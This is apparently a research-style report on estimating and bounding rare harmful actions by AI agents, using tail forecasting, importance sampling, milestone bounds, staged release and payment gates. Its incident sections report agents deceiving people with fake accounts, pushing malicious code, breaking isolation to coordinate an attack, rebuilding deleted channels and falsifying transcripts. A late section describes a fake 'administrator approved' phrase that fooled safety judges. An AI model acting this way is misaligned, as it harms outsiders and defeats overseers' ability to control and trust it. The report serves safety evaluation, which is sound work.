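Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote up to 100,000 requests from the same prompt. In most of these tests, the harmful behaviour was producing one fixed sentence or keyword. The forecasting methods used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the risk from the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000.

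The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, it was 86 percent. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20. Errors this large are tolerable when deciding whether an agent needs more testing, but they are too large to support a precise claim about its harm rate.

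Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The method underestimated the riskiest query 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

The researchers also forecast choices that resemble an agent's. They gave a model up to 100,000 sets of instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to make a change that would temporarily shut it down. When no instructions in the test had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, forecasts of the bad answer's highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average. But the model only picked answers, and it may behave differently when it has tools.

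All these tests kept the kind of query fixed, and Jones and colleagues report that the deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. They expect the trend to continue beyond that scale, but checking this would require millions or billions of queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how the forecast can fail even within that range. It requires that the tail stay straight and that the test include the kinds of query that will be riskiest in deployment. In their example, a dangerous prompt occurs once in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably contain none of these, so its ten highest scores would all come from ordinary prompts. Ten billion uses would contain about a hundred of the dangerous ones.

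They tried the forecast on real prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. It was too low for all 11 models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low even though the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set. The forecast therefore can't be relied on to err on the side of caution for other prompts and harms, as it mostly did in Jones and colleagues' tests.

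Schwarzer and Niekum propose fixing this by training the model so that its riskiest cases follow the line. They tested this on an agent moving through a small simulated grid, where about 0.15 percent of layouts contained many traps. This training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. The special training had a clear advantage only after a further statistical correction, which raised its factor to 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training. They acknowledge that training against a risk score can also make the score a worse measure of the real risk.

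### Sampling rare outputs cheaply

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for every test query, and measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by direct sampling takes tens of thousands of replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of replies needed by using importance sampling. This method draws replies from an altered model that does harm more often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

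They create the unsafe model by steering the original's activations. Each harmful reply x then counts not as 1 but as

(probability that the original writes x) / (probability that the unsafe model writes x)

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of replies sampled. Suppose the unsafe assistant leaks data in half of 500 replies, and the original assistant is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those 250 replies. The estimate is then 250/5,000, divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from the original assistant would have a 95 percent chance of containing no leak.

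In practice the weights vary, and a few very large ones can make the estimate unreliable. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the unsafe model close to the original, by blending the two models' predictions or by switching to the original after the first part of a reply. They choose the settings using a tenth of the queries.

The tests covered five fairly small models and 313 plainly harmful requests. The method's estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The direct samples also show that testing only one reply per request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each once, choosing the most likely word at each step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

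Importance sampling can miss a harm that the unsafe model rarely produces. If the original assistant leaks data equally often in email text and in attachments, but the unsafe version almost never uses attachments, a typical sample will give an estimate of about half the true leak rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage, and warns that the estimate can be far too low even when the unsafe model produces many harmful replies. The method also depends on access to the model's weights and on a judge to recognise harm.

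Small changes in wording can matter more than any of these errors. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19 percent. An estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other people word the same request differently.

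To predict risk on unseen queries, they randomly assigned 30 percent of the 7,725 rewritten requests to the test and used the other 70 percent to represent deployment. If F is the share of test queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. They report that these predictions were reliable at different values of τ.

This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues' forecasts. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and because each request had 25 versions, nearly every request appeared in some version in both sets. The test shows that the estimates hold for new wordings of familiar requests, but not that they would hold for new requests or for a deployment a thousand times larger.

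Newer methods remove some practical obstacles. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift sampling effort to the partial replies that look most likely to end in harm. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) don't need access to the model's weights. They define increasingly severe levels of a behaviour, estimate how often a prompt that reaches one level also reaches the next, and multiply the results. If one prompt in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and one in ten of those reaches the third, the estimated probability of reaching the third level is 1 in 1,000.

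Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long replies. However, they generated the prompts artificially and caution that the probabilities are useful for comparing models but not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

### Tasks with several stages

Some harms require an agent to succeed at several steps. To get around the household's cap, a thief might need the assistant to answer a stranger's email, save the stranger as a supplier, switch on a second payment tool and send money through it. Testers can start the assistant at each of these steps and count how often it takes the next one.

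*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* examines what such tests show about a campaign of many attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. That depends heavily on how much progress a failure erases. If the household wipes the assistant's memory after each failed attempt, the thief has to start again and needs four successes in a row. If the assistant keeps the saved supplier and the new tool in its memory, the thief loses only the failed attempt.

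For k milestones that each succeed with a small probability p, the chance that a campaign of B attempts completes the task is approximately

- B × pᵏ if every failure erases all progress
- (Bp)ᵏ / k! if the agent keeps all its progress

With four milestones, a 1 percent success rate at each and 100 attempts, the thief has about a one in a million chance of passing all four if failures erase progress. If the assistant keeps its progress, the chance is 1.8 percent.

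The main example in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* uses a 2024 test by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini models failed all ten trials at each of four milestones. The aim is to find how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. The calculation goes as follows:

1. An agent that succeeds with probability p at every milestone fails all 40 trials with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this to 2.5 percent gives a p of 8.8 percent. Ten trials at one milestone would give a bound of 31 percent for that milestone alone, but the record makes it unlikely that all four rates are so high.
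2. The probability of four successes in a row is at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Unequal milestone rates that fit the record equally well give a smaller product.
3. If failures erase all progress, the agent needs four consecutive successes, and such a run can begin at B − 3 places in a campaign of B attempts. The risk is therefore at most (B − 3)/16,600, which stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts.
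4. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes anywhere in the campaign. With a success rate of 8.8 percent, the chance is 0.8 percent in 10 attempts and 1.2 percent in 11, so the limit is 10.

A more exact calculation raises the first limit to 185, because failed runs use up attempts. The second limit is already exact. If an agent with these success rates kept its progress after failures, it would almost certainly complete the task within 169 attempts, so a tester who wrongly assumed that failures erase progress could be badly misled.

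The difference grows with the size of the campaign. To show that a million attempts carry a risk below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 1,200 clean trials if failures erase progress, and about 16 million if the agent retains that progress. For the household, wiping the assistant's memory after a suspicious email could therefore strengthen the claim more than much extra testing would, provided the wipe also removes saved suppliers and restores the settings.

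### When attempts share a cause

These limits rest on the condition that the chance of the next attempt succeeding in deployment is no higher than the success rate in the test at that milestone. This must be true whatever has happened before, including everything in the agent's memory and everything an attacker has learned. It isn't enough for the two rates to be equal on average.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* gives a counterexample with two milestones. Suppose that in one campaign in ten, the assistant has lost its instruction to distrust strangers and takes every step a thief asks for, while in the other nine it takes none. Testers who start a fresh campaign for each trial will measure a 10 percent success rate at both milestones, which matches the average rates in deployment.

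If attempts were independent, the chance of passing both milestones in two attempts would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. The true chance is 10 percent, because a thief who passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second. With a shared cause that occurs once in 1,000 campaigns, multiplying as if attempts were independent would give 1 in 1,000,000, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000.

A shared cause makes harmful steps tend to succeed together. This makes a harm that needs several successes more likely, but it lowers the chance of at least one harm when each takes only a single step.

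Without the condition, testing the milestones separately has no advantage over testing the whole task. The chance of completing the task in one pass could be as high as the lowest milestone rate, which the 40 clean trials limit only to 8.8 percent, the same bound that 40 clean trials of the whole task would give. With the condition, the bound is 0.006 percent, so almost all of the apparent strength of the evidence comes from an assumption that the trials don't test.

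The condition can also fail because the agent learns from earlier attempts or because testers set up the milestones unrealistically. For example, testers might add the thief to the supplier list themselves. In a real campaign, the assistant's memory would also contain a friendly exchange with the thief, which would make it more likely to pay.

Multiplying milestone success rates also assumes that the milestones are the only route to harm. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested this on ten tasks for agents that used a terminal and ran Python code. They compared the multiplied rates with how often the agents completed the whole task. The true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5 percent interval for one task when they counted only runs that passed every milestone in order, and for seven tasks when they counted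 any run with the right final answer. In the second case, the estimates were consistently too low.

The agents found other ways to reach the answer, even though the researchers had chosen highly sequential tasks. A thief usually has more possible routes than those tasks allowed. If the assistant can pay someone it hasn't saved as a supplier, a clean record at the second milestone provides no protection.

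*SafetyDrift* (2026) allows for more than one route by tracking an agent's accumulated state, such as the data it has read, the tools it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It models movement between states as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Suppose an assistant has read personal data, and at each further step has a 2 percent chance of leaking it, an 8 percent chance of finishing safely and a 90 percent chance of continuing in the same state. Its chance of eventually leaking the data is 2/(2 + 8), or 20 percent. If the agent had lost an instruction and the recorded state omitted this, the calculation would be wrong in the same way as the two-milestone bound.

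### Which methods have been tried on agents

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from text, as the table shows.

| Method | Tests so far |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating from the highest scores | Text and multiple-choice answers (Jones and colleagues); an agent in a simulated grid, without software tools (Schwarzer and Niekum) |
| Sampling from an unsafe version of the model | Single text replies (Angell and colleagues) |
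| Multiplying across levels of severity | The length and repetitiveness of text replies (Eshra and colleagues) |
| Multiplying milestone success rates | Agents using a terminal and Python (Højmark and colleagues) |
| Limits for campaigns of many attempts | A calculation from published agent tests, with no new runs (*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*) |

Applying the text methods to agents would take a lot of testing. Estimating elicitation probabilities for 1,000 situations with 100 runs each takes 100,000 episodes, and every run must start with the same mailbox, bank balance and memory. Testers could run fewer episodes by stopping early on situations that are clearly not among the riskiest, as Jones and colleagues suggest for text.

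Another problem with importance sampling is that the weights multiply over an agent's steps. If the original model is half as likely as the unsafe one to take each of 20 steps, the weight is about one in a million, and small differences between episodes can change it greatly. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to longer conversations with a simulated user, but leave the experiments to future work.

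Williams and colleagues suggest another way to choose which real conversations to replay in OpenAI's method. Testers would replay more of the conversations where misbehaviour seems likely, then correct the results for this oversampling. They note that this would still miss harms from a new tool if old conversations give the model little reason to use it.

Sampling harmful behaviour also carries a risk that extrapolation avoids. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. An unsafe agent with working tools could send emails or move money, rather than only produce harmful text, so testers would have to run the agent in a sealed copy of the system.

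## What testing in one deployment leaves unknown

Every episode run in a sealed copy of a household's system uses the same mailbox, accounts, permissions, model version and instructions. If a harm depends on something this household lacks, it won't appear there, however many episodes are run. Testing in the household's live system has the same limit.

### Ten thousand episodes in one household

Suppose one household in 20 pays some bills from a joint account, and the assistant leaves those payments out when it adds up the day's total. It exceeds the cap in 1 percent of episodes in these households and never in the others. If all households use the assistant equally, it exceeds the cap in 0.05 percent of episodes overall.

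A tester who picks one household at random has a 95 percent chance of picking a safe one. After 10,000 clean episodes there, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 0.03 percent. The bound is correct for that household but too low for households in general, so a method that should be wrong at most 5 percent of the time would be wrong 95 percent of the time. The outcomes of two episodes in the same household have a correlation of only about 0.01, but the resulting design effect reduces the 10,000 episodes to the equivalent of about 104 independent ones.

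For a claim about households in general, the trial unit is the household. One clean household is one clean trial, however long the test lasts, and at 95 percent confidence it rules out only the possibility that more than 95 percent of households are dangerous. If 5 percent of households have the dangerous feature, the chance that d independently chosen households include at least one of them is

1 − 0.95ᵈ

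This reaches 95 percent at 59 households. They have to be chosen independently, because 59 employees of one bank may all have the same kind of account. Households tested in the same week also share that week's conditions, so testing them would miss a fault that appears only when the bank redesigns its payment page a month later.

Including a dangerous household is not enough if the tester leaves before it causes any harm. Let q be the share of dangerous households, h their harm rate per episode, and m the number of episodes in each household. The probability that the whole test looks clean is

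(1 − q(1 − (1 − h)ᵐ))ᵈ

The table shows how many households it takes to reduce this to 5 percent when q is 5 percent and h is 1 percent.

| Episodes per household | Chance that a dangerous household reveals itself | Households needed | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5,990 | 5,990 |
| 30 | 26% | 229 | 6,870 |
| 300 | 95% | 62 | 18,600 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 59 | 590,000 |

Increasing the number of episodes per household from 30 to 300 means testing 167 fewer households, which is worthwhile if each one is expensive to set up. Going from 300 to 10,000 removes only three more households and takes over 30 times as many episodes. Extra episodes help until harmful behavior in a dangerous household would probably have shown up. After that, only testing more households helps. A family that wants a claim about its own assistant should run more episodes and doesn't need to test other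 households.

### The July 2026 incident at the UK's AI Security Institute

In a July 2026 incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), both the configuration and the links between runs affected the results. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models and later discovered that agents in 10 of the runs had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of which targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

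In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline from AISI's technical report. The agent searched GitHub and found a project that it seems to have wrongly connected with its task. It proposed a change containing the malicious code and wrote to both maintainers under invented names. When somebody warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to post a supposedly independent review.

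A maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious had opened the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because of people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But in other runs, the agent had the instructions it needed and still went beyond the task.

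AISI stresses that it saw only a few events under very specific conditions and can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute makes a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." The same caution should apply to the 112 runs without unsanctioned actions, which are equally specific to this configuration and are little evidence of how the same models would treat a household's inbox.

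AISI discovered the incident almost by accident. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on July 25. The alert came from general network monitoring because nobody had built a monitor to watch this evaluation while it ran. Without the Tor traffic, AISI might have recorded the 10 runs as ordinary attempts at the challenge. It is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

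### Runs that influence each other

Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs (8 percent), but the rate varied widely by model. It was 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 (21 percent), 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3 percent) and none of 44 for the other five models combined. If those 44 runs were split evenly, each of the five models had about nine, and nine runs without such an action still leave an upper bound of 28 percent on a model's rate.

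AISI says that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent, so counting them as separate failures would be a mistake.

Even the figure of 9 in 43 is hard to interpret, because the runs were not independent. They had separate virtual machines but shared the internet. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, which later agents found and used. Some of the nine might have stayed within bounds if an earlier agent had left nothing behind.

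Such links also make a clean record weaker evidence. Suppose there are 43 runs in sequence, each with a 2 percent chance of starting an attack unprompted. Once a run does so, what it leaves behind raises the chance to 25 percent for every later run. On average, about 9.5 percent of runs will be harmful. If the runs were independent and each had a 9.5 percent chance of being harmful, all 43 would be clean only 1.4 percent of the time. With the links, all 43 are clean 42 percent of the time, and testers who saw that result would calculate an upper bound of 6.7 percent, well below the true average.

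OpenAI had a much larger case the same month. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents in a cyber evaluation found a way to communicate, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, traced assignments received by 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents to a single coordinating agent. Some agents also risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. The successes and failures of agents that coordinate like this can't be counted as separate trials.

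Isolation can also fail again after a repair. According to Scientific American, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and deleted the agents' message board, but the agents re-created it by another method. Testers should therefore check isolation with a positive control, as they do for a detector. They could place a harmless made-up phrase in one run and search for it in the others. If the phrase appears in another run, they should count the whole batch as one trial.

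### When the test itself does harm

In both incidents, the test burdened outsiders. A volunteer maintainer had to deal with fake reviewers, and Hugging Face with an attack. Testing in more deployments exposes more people to such risks. In the joint-account example, a live test of 62 households with 300 episodes each would cause about nine real breaches of the cap on average, unless the testers stopped after the first.

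Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents. AISI is now adding monitors that can block actions as they happen, and will require a reason for every decision to grant internet access. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) says test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. But the more testers restrict an agent, the less the test resembles a deployment without those restrictions. One way to avoid this problem is to keep the restrictions in deployment.

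### When something changes after the test

AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. By its own account, it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. In effect, it had relied on evidence from old models to judge the risk from new ones.

A clean record can lose its relevance when the system changes. The most obvious change is a new model, but a developer might also add a line to the prompt, or the household might connect a second bank account. Users can change their behaviour too. A user may read every email before the assistant sends it in the first month, then stop after six clean months. Mistakes that the user would have caught then reach the recipient.

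Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, ask how much an operator can learn about a planned change from existing logs. Their method replays each logged episode under the new rule until the first point where the new rule would have acted differently. For the household, say that the logs come from a period when every payment went through, and that the operator now wants a gate that blocks single payments above $500. Each episode then falls into one of three groups:

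- **No payment above $500.** The gate would have changed nothing, so the logged outcome stands.
- **A blocked payment that ends the episode.** The operator counts any harm that came before the block and decides how to value the unfinished task.
- **A blocked payment after which the assistant may try again.** The log can't show what happens next. The assistant might ask the user, or it might split the payment into two of $300. The operator needs similar logged cases, a rerun from a saved copy of the system at that moment, or a worst-case assumption.

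The method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent does not know about the change in advance. When the researchers used the agent's prompt to tell it about a gate, the agent abandoned tasks more often than the replay had predicted.

They tested the method on agents that run commands in a sealed computer system, where harm meant breaking a stated policy. They tried to predict, from a log of 7,200 episodes, the effect of two gates that let the agent try again after a refusal. They would approve a gate only if they could show that the harm rate was at most 25 percent and that the agent still completed enough of its tasks.

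| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rates consistent with the log | 24.4 to 34.5% | 10.0 to 45.1% |
| Estimate after rerunning the blocked episodes | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to make either decision. Rerunning only the blocked episodes led to the correct decision in both cases, with half as many agent calls as a live test would have needed. A simpler method, treating every refusal in the log as the end of the episode, gave a figure of 24.5 percent for gate 1 and would have led to its approval.

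Small gaps in a log can weaken the conclusions a test supports. For a gate that ends the episode, the researchers could certify a harm rate of at most 6.4 percent if the log recorded when each harm happened. If it recorded only whether an episode contained harm, that limit rose to 15.9 percent, because the researchers could not tell which harms the gate would have prevented. The log also has to be accurate, and METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the OpenAI transcripts it examined.

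Replay did not help with testing a new model. Given the same inputs and random seeds, the old model reproduced every logged episode in the sample, while the new one reproduced none of 99. The new model may have acted just as safely in different ways, but the operator would have to run new tests from the start to find out. The experiments used fairly small models from one family, and the models were not trying to evade oversight, so the method may work less well with agents that are.

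### How much old evidence is worth

An operator who believes that a change has not made things worse can give the old record partial weight. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate this weight with conservative Bayesian inference. In their example, a self-driving car has a clean record from autumn and winter, and an assessor wants to show that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 driving situations in spring and summer. The assessor starts with two beliefs:

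- With 80 percent confidence, the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 in each period.
- With 90 percent confidence, the failure rate is no higher in spring and summer than in autumn and winter. The evidence for this is that difficult situations make up 9 percent of summer driving and 14 percent of winter driving.

After 200 clean summer situations, the assessor's worst-case confidence is 84.4 percent without winter evidence and 89.9 percent with 1,000 clean winter situations. Those 1,000 winter situations raise confidence about as much as 120 more clean summer situations would. Adding more winter driving helps less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

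The car's software stayed the same throughout this example, and the researchers leave software changes to future work. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter about such changes and requires test evidence to come from the same software version. It describes reusing data from older versions of machine-learning components as probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

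For agents, the strict view seems right when the model changes but too strict for some smaller changes. If a household stops its assistant from paying new recipients, it has good reason to believe that the risk has not increased, although it should check whether the assistant looks for a way round the restriction. With a new model, the household has no such reason, and even good test results may not provide one. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercises because of better training or because they recognised the tests.

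### Agents that work together

Evidence about individual agents may not apply when they work together. Zhao, Xu and colleagues had one agent start a task and a second take over its files. The second agent broke the policy in 11.5 percent of real relays, compared with 17.8 percent of runs when tested from a clean start and about 11.9 percent when tested from a saved copy of the handover. Testing from a clean start overstated the risk here, but it could understate the risk in another system. Both agents broke the policy in the same relay four times as often as would be expected if their violations were independent.

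The rules that govern a group of agents also affect outcomes. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, had three agents play a game in which each holds some resources and they must jointly contribute enough to reach a target. If they fall short, a rule determines which of them the game eliminates. Chen tested five rules with seven models in 228 versions of the game, changing only the rule in each comparison. For each model, the average share of agents eliminated differed by 22 to 58 percentage points between the safest rule and the least safe.

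No rule was safest for every model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro, with 9 percent of agents eliminated on average, but the least safe for four other models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 58 percent were eliminated under that rule. A single phrase could also change the results. When it named the agent that would bear the loss, the other GPT-5.1 agents let that agent be eliminated in 81 percent of games, up from 22 percent, although the payoffs were the same.

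This is an artificial game with older models, and being eliminated from it is not a real harm, so the percentages don't predict what would happen in an office where several agents share a budget. But the experiment isolates the effect of the rule, and the effect was large for every model. An operator who changes how agents share work or penalties should treat the changed system as a new configuration, even if the agents are the same.

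### Releasing in stages

The usual reply is that a developer doesn't have to settle the question before release, but can begin with a few deployments and add more as the agent continues to operate without harmful actions. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how fast the number of deployments can grow this way. They call the process confidence bootstrapping and apply it to self-driving vehicles.

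Instead of estimating a failure rate, they ask how likely it is that the next stretch of operation will be free of mishaps. The assessor begins with a probability P that the system has no dangerous faults and so will never fail. If it does have faults, it fails at some unknown rate r per trip. After T clean trips, the probability that the next kT trips will also be clean is

(P + (1 − P)(1 − r)⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ᵀ) / (P + (1 − P)(1 − r)ᵀ)

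The method uses whichever value of r makes this probability lowest. If r is very low, a mishap in the next stretch is unlikely, and if r were very high, one would probably have happened already, so the worst value lies in between. The answer then depends only on P and k. With P at 92 percent, a clean period of any length justifies 95 percent confidence that the next stretch, five times as long, will also be free of mishaps. Bishop and colleagues call that next stretch the confidence horizon.

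For an assessor to be 95 percent confident that the agent will take no harmful actions over a future period as long as the past one, P must be 82 percent. For a period 100 times as long, P must be about 95 percent, so the clean record adds almost nothing to the assessor's prior confidence.

The horizon is an amount of operation, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. In one example, five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap. If the fleet stayed at five, the horizon would be 120 months. If the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to 10 months, then grows again as the fleet accumulates more operation without a mishap. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the horizon from falling below about 15 months.

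An agent's developer can expand deployment much faster than a vehicle factory can expand production. If 100 households each run ten episodes a day, they complete 30,000 episodes in 30 days. If all of those are clean, they support a prediction of another 150,000 clean episodes at the same P. Those 150,000 episodes would take 150 days with 100 households, 15 days with 1,000, and a day and a half with 10,000. A software company could reach 10,000 households overnight.

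The calculation has conditions that agents often don't meet:

- **The system stays the same.** A new version needs its own clean record, unless the developer can show that it is no worse than the old one.
- **Future use resembles past use.** The first households are often enthusiasts with tidy accounts. Choosing households at random for each stage makes the early ones more representative.
- **Nothing has gone wrong yet.** One mishap proves that the system can fail, so the argument from P collapses.
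- **P is high for a good reason.** Bishop and colleagues consider a substantial chance of perfection plausible for a simple safety monitor in a controlled environment, but not for complex software based on machine learning.

For complex systems, they suggest assuming a very low failure rate instead of perfection. This limits how far confidence can grow. If the assessor believes only that the agent fails in at most one episode in a million, confidence that the next 150,000 episodes will be clean can never exceed 86 percent, however many clean episodes came before.

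*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk about self-driving vehicles, raises the more basic objection that relying on incident-free operation exposes the public to undue risk, even when developers also assume that the system is probably perfect. It argues that releasing updates in phases has the same problem. It proposes basing decisions to expand deployment on the safety case, meaning the whole argument and evidence that the system is safe, rather than on testing alone.

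The two sides agree more than they seem to. Bishop and colleagues also say that any large expansion depends mostly on the confidence people had before they started, which has to come from other evidence. The two sides differ more over whether a calculated risk to the first users is acceptable. Those users rely on the system when least is known about it, and they may not have agreed to be part of a test.

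A developer can reduce how much the first users could lose by limiting the agent's permissions as well as the number of deployments. For example, the first 100 households could have a daily cap of $50 instead of $1,000. But raising the cap later changes the configuration, and a clean record of small payments provides little evidence of how the assistant would handle a $900 invoice.

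## When a harmful action can be ruled out

A gate outside the model can apply the same check to a $900 invoice as to a $9 one. Suppose the household's bank accepts payments only from such a gate. The gate adds up what each recipient has received that day and sends a new payment only if

total so far + new payment ≤ $1,000

Each day's total starts at zero, and the gate blocks any payment that would take it above the cap. The total therefore stays within the cap however many payments the agent makes.

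This argument doesn't depend on the model, so it also applies to untested emails, assistants that recognise tests and assistants with hidden triggers. A clean test record gives only an upper bound on the harm rate in episodes like those tested. The gate prevents the harm in every episode, provided that certain assumptions about the system are true. People who rely on the gate therefore need evidence for those assumptions rather than an estimate of the harm rate.

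### Rules that a gate can enforce

In 2000 Fred Schneider, who had earlier helped to define safety properties, showed that a program which watches another program run and steps in before a violation can enforce only safety properties. Ray adapts this result to gates that must decide before an agent's irreversible action takes effect. In Ray's sense, a gate enforces a rule if it meets two conditions:

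- **Soundness:** whatever the agent proposes, the actions that go through never break the rule.
- **Transparency:** if the agent's proposals obey the rule, the gate never blocks or changes any of them.

Without the second condition, a gate that blocked everything would count as enforcing every safety rule.

Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can compute, from past actions and the proposed one, whether the proposed action would complete a violation. Half of the proof describes how to build such a gate, which records past actions and refuses exactly the actions that would complete a violation. The other half shows why no other rule can be enforced. One such rule is that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If the gate blocks a payment, it interferes with an agent that would have sent the confirmation. If it allows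 the payment, the agent may never confirm, and the gate can't take the money back. A program could enforce this rule if it could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but the gate must decide immediately.

A gate with reliable records and a trusted clock can therefore enforce the household's cap and revocation rules. For the personal-data rule, it can check whether a recipient is on the approved list, but it needs a fallible judge to recognise personal data.

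The household wouldn't need the judge if it adopted a stricter rule that the assistant never emails anyone who isn't on the list. A gate can enforce that rule, which would keep personal data from reaching unlisted recipients by email but would also stop the assistant from emailing a new electrician for a quote.

### A fallible judge inside the gate

If the household keeps the original rule, its gate scores each email for personal data and blocks any that score above a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer leaks but blocks more harmless emails. Ray sets the threshold with conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses examples already known to break the rule. If an episode has up to H emails and the household accepts a probability δ of a leak per episode, a miss rate of δ/H per email is low enough, because the chances of a miss add up to at most δ over the episode.

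The result is a statistical limit that holds on average over episodes and possible sets of calibration examples, not for each email. It assumes that leaks in deployment resemble those examples. The method can also require a lot of data, because with n examples it can't certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1), even if the judge catches them all. To limit the leak probability to 1 percent with 20 emails per episode, the household would need at least 1,999 example leaks. Ray notes that calibrating on whole episodes removes the division by H, which would reduce the minimum to 99 episodes.

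Ray tried this with 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of them malicious. With a target miss rate of 5 percent, every judge blocked everything after calibration. The small sample explains this better than the judges' quality does, because each calibration used only half of the malicious instructions, and 18 examples are too few to certify a miss rate below about 5.3 percent. With a 10 percent target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of malicious instructions but blocked 78 percent of harmless ones.

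An attacker can make the limit invalid by changing what the judge reads. When Ray added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rates of 8 out of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η, the limit on the probability of a leak rises from δ to

δ + Hη

With 20 emails per episode, an increase η of 1 percentage point per email adds 20 percentage points to the limit. The household could compensate with a stricter threshold if it knew how large η could be, but attack experiments show only that η is at least as large as the increase they produced.

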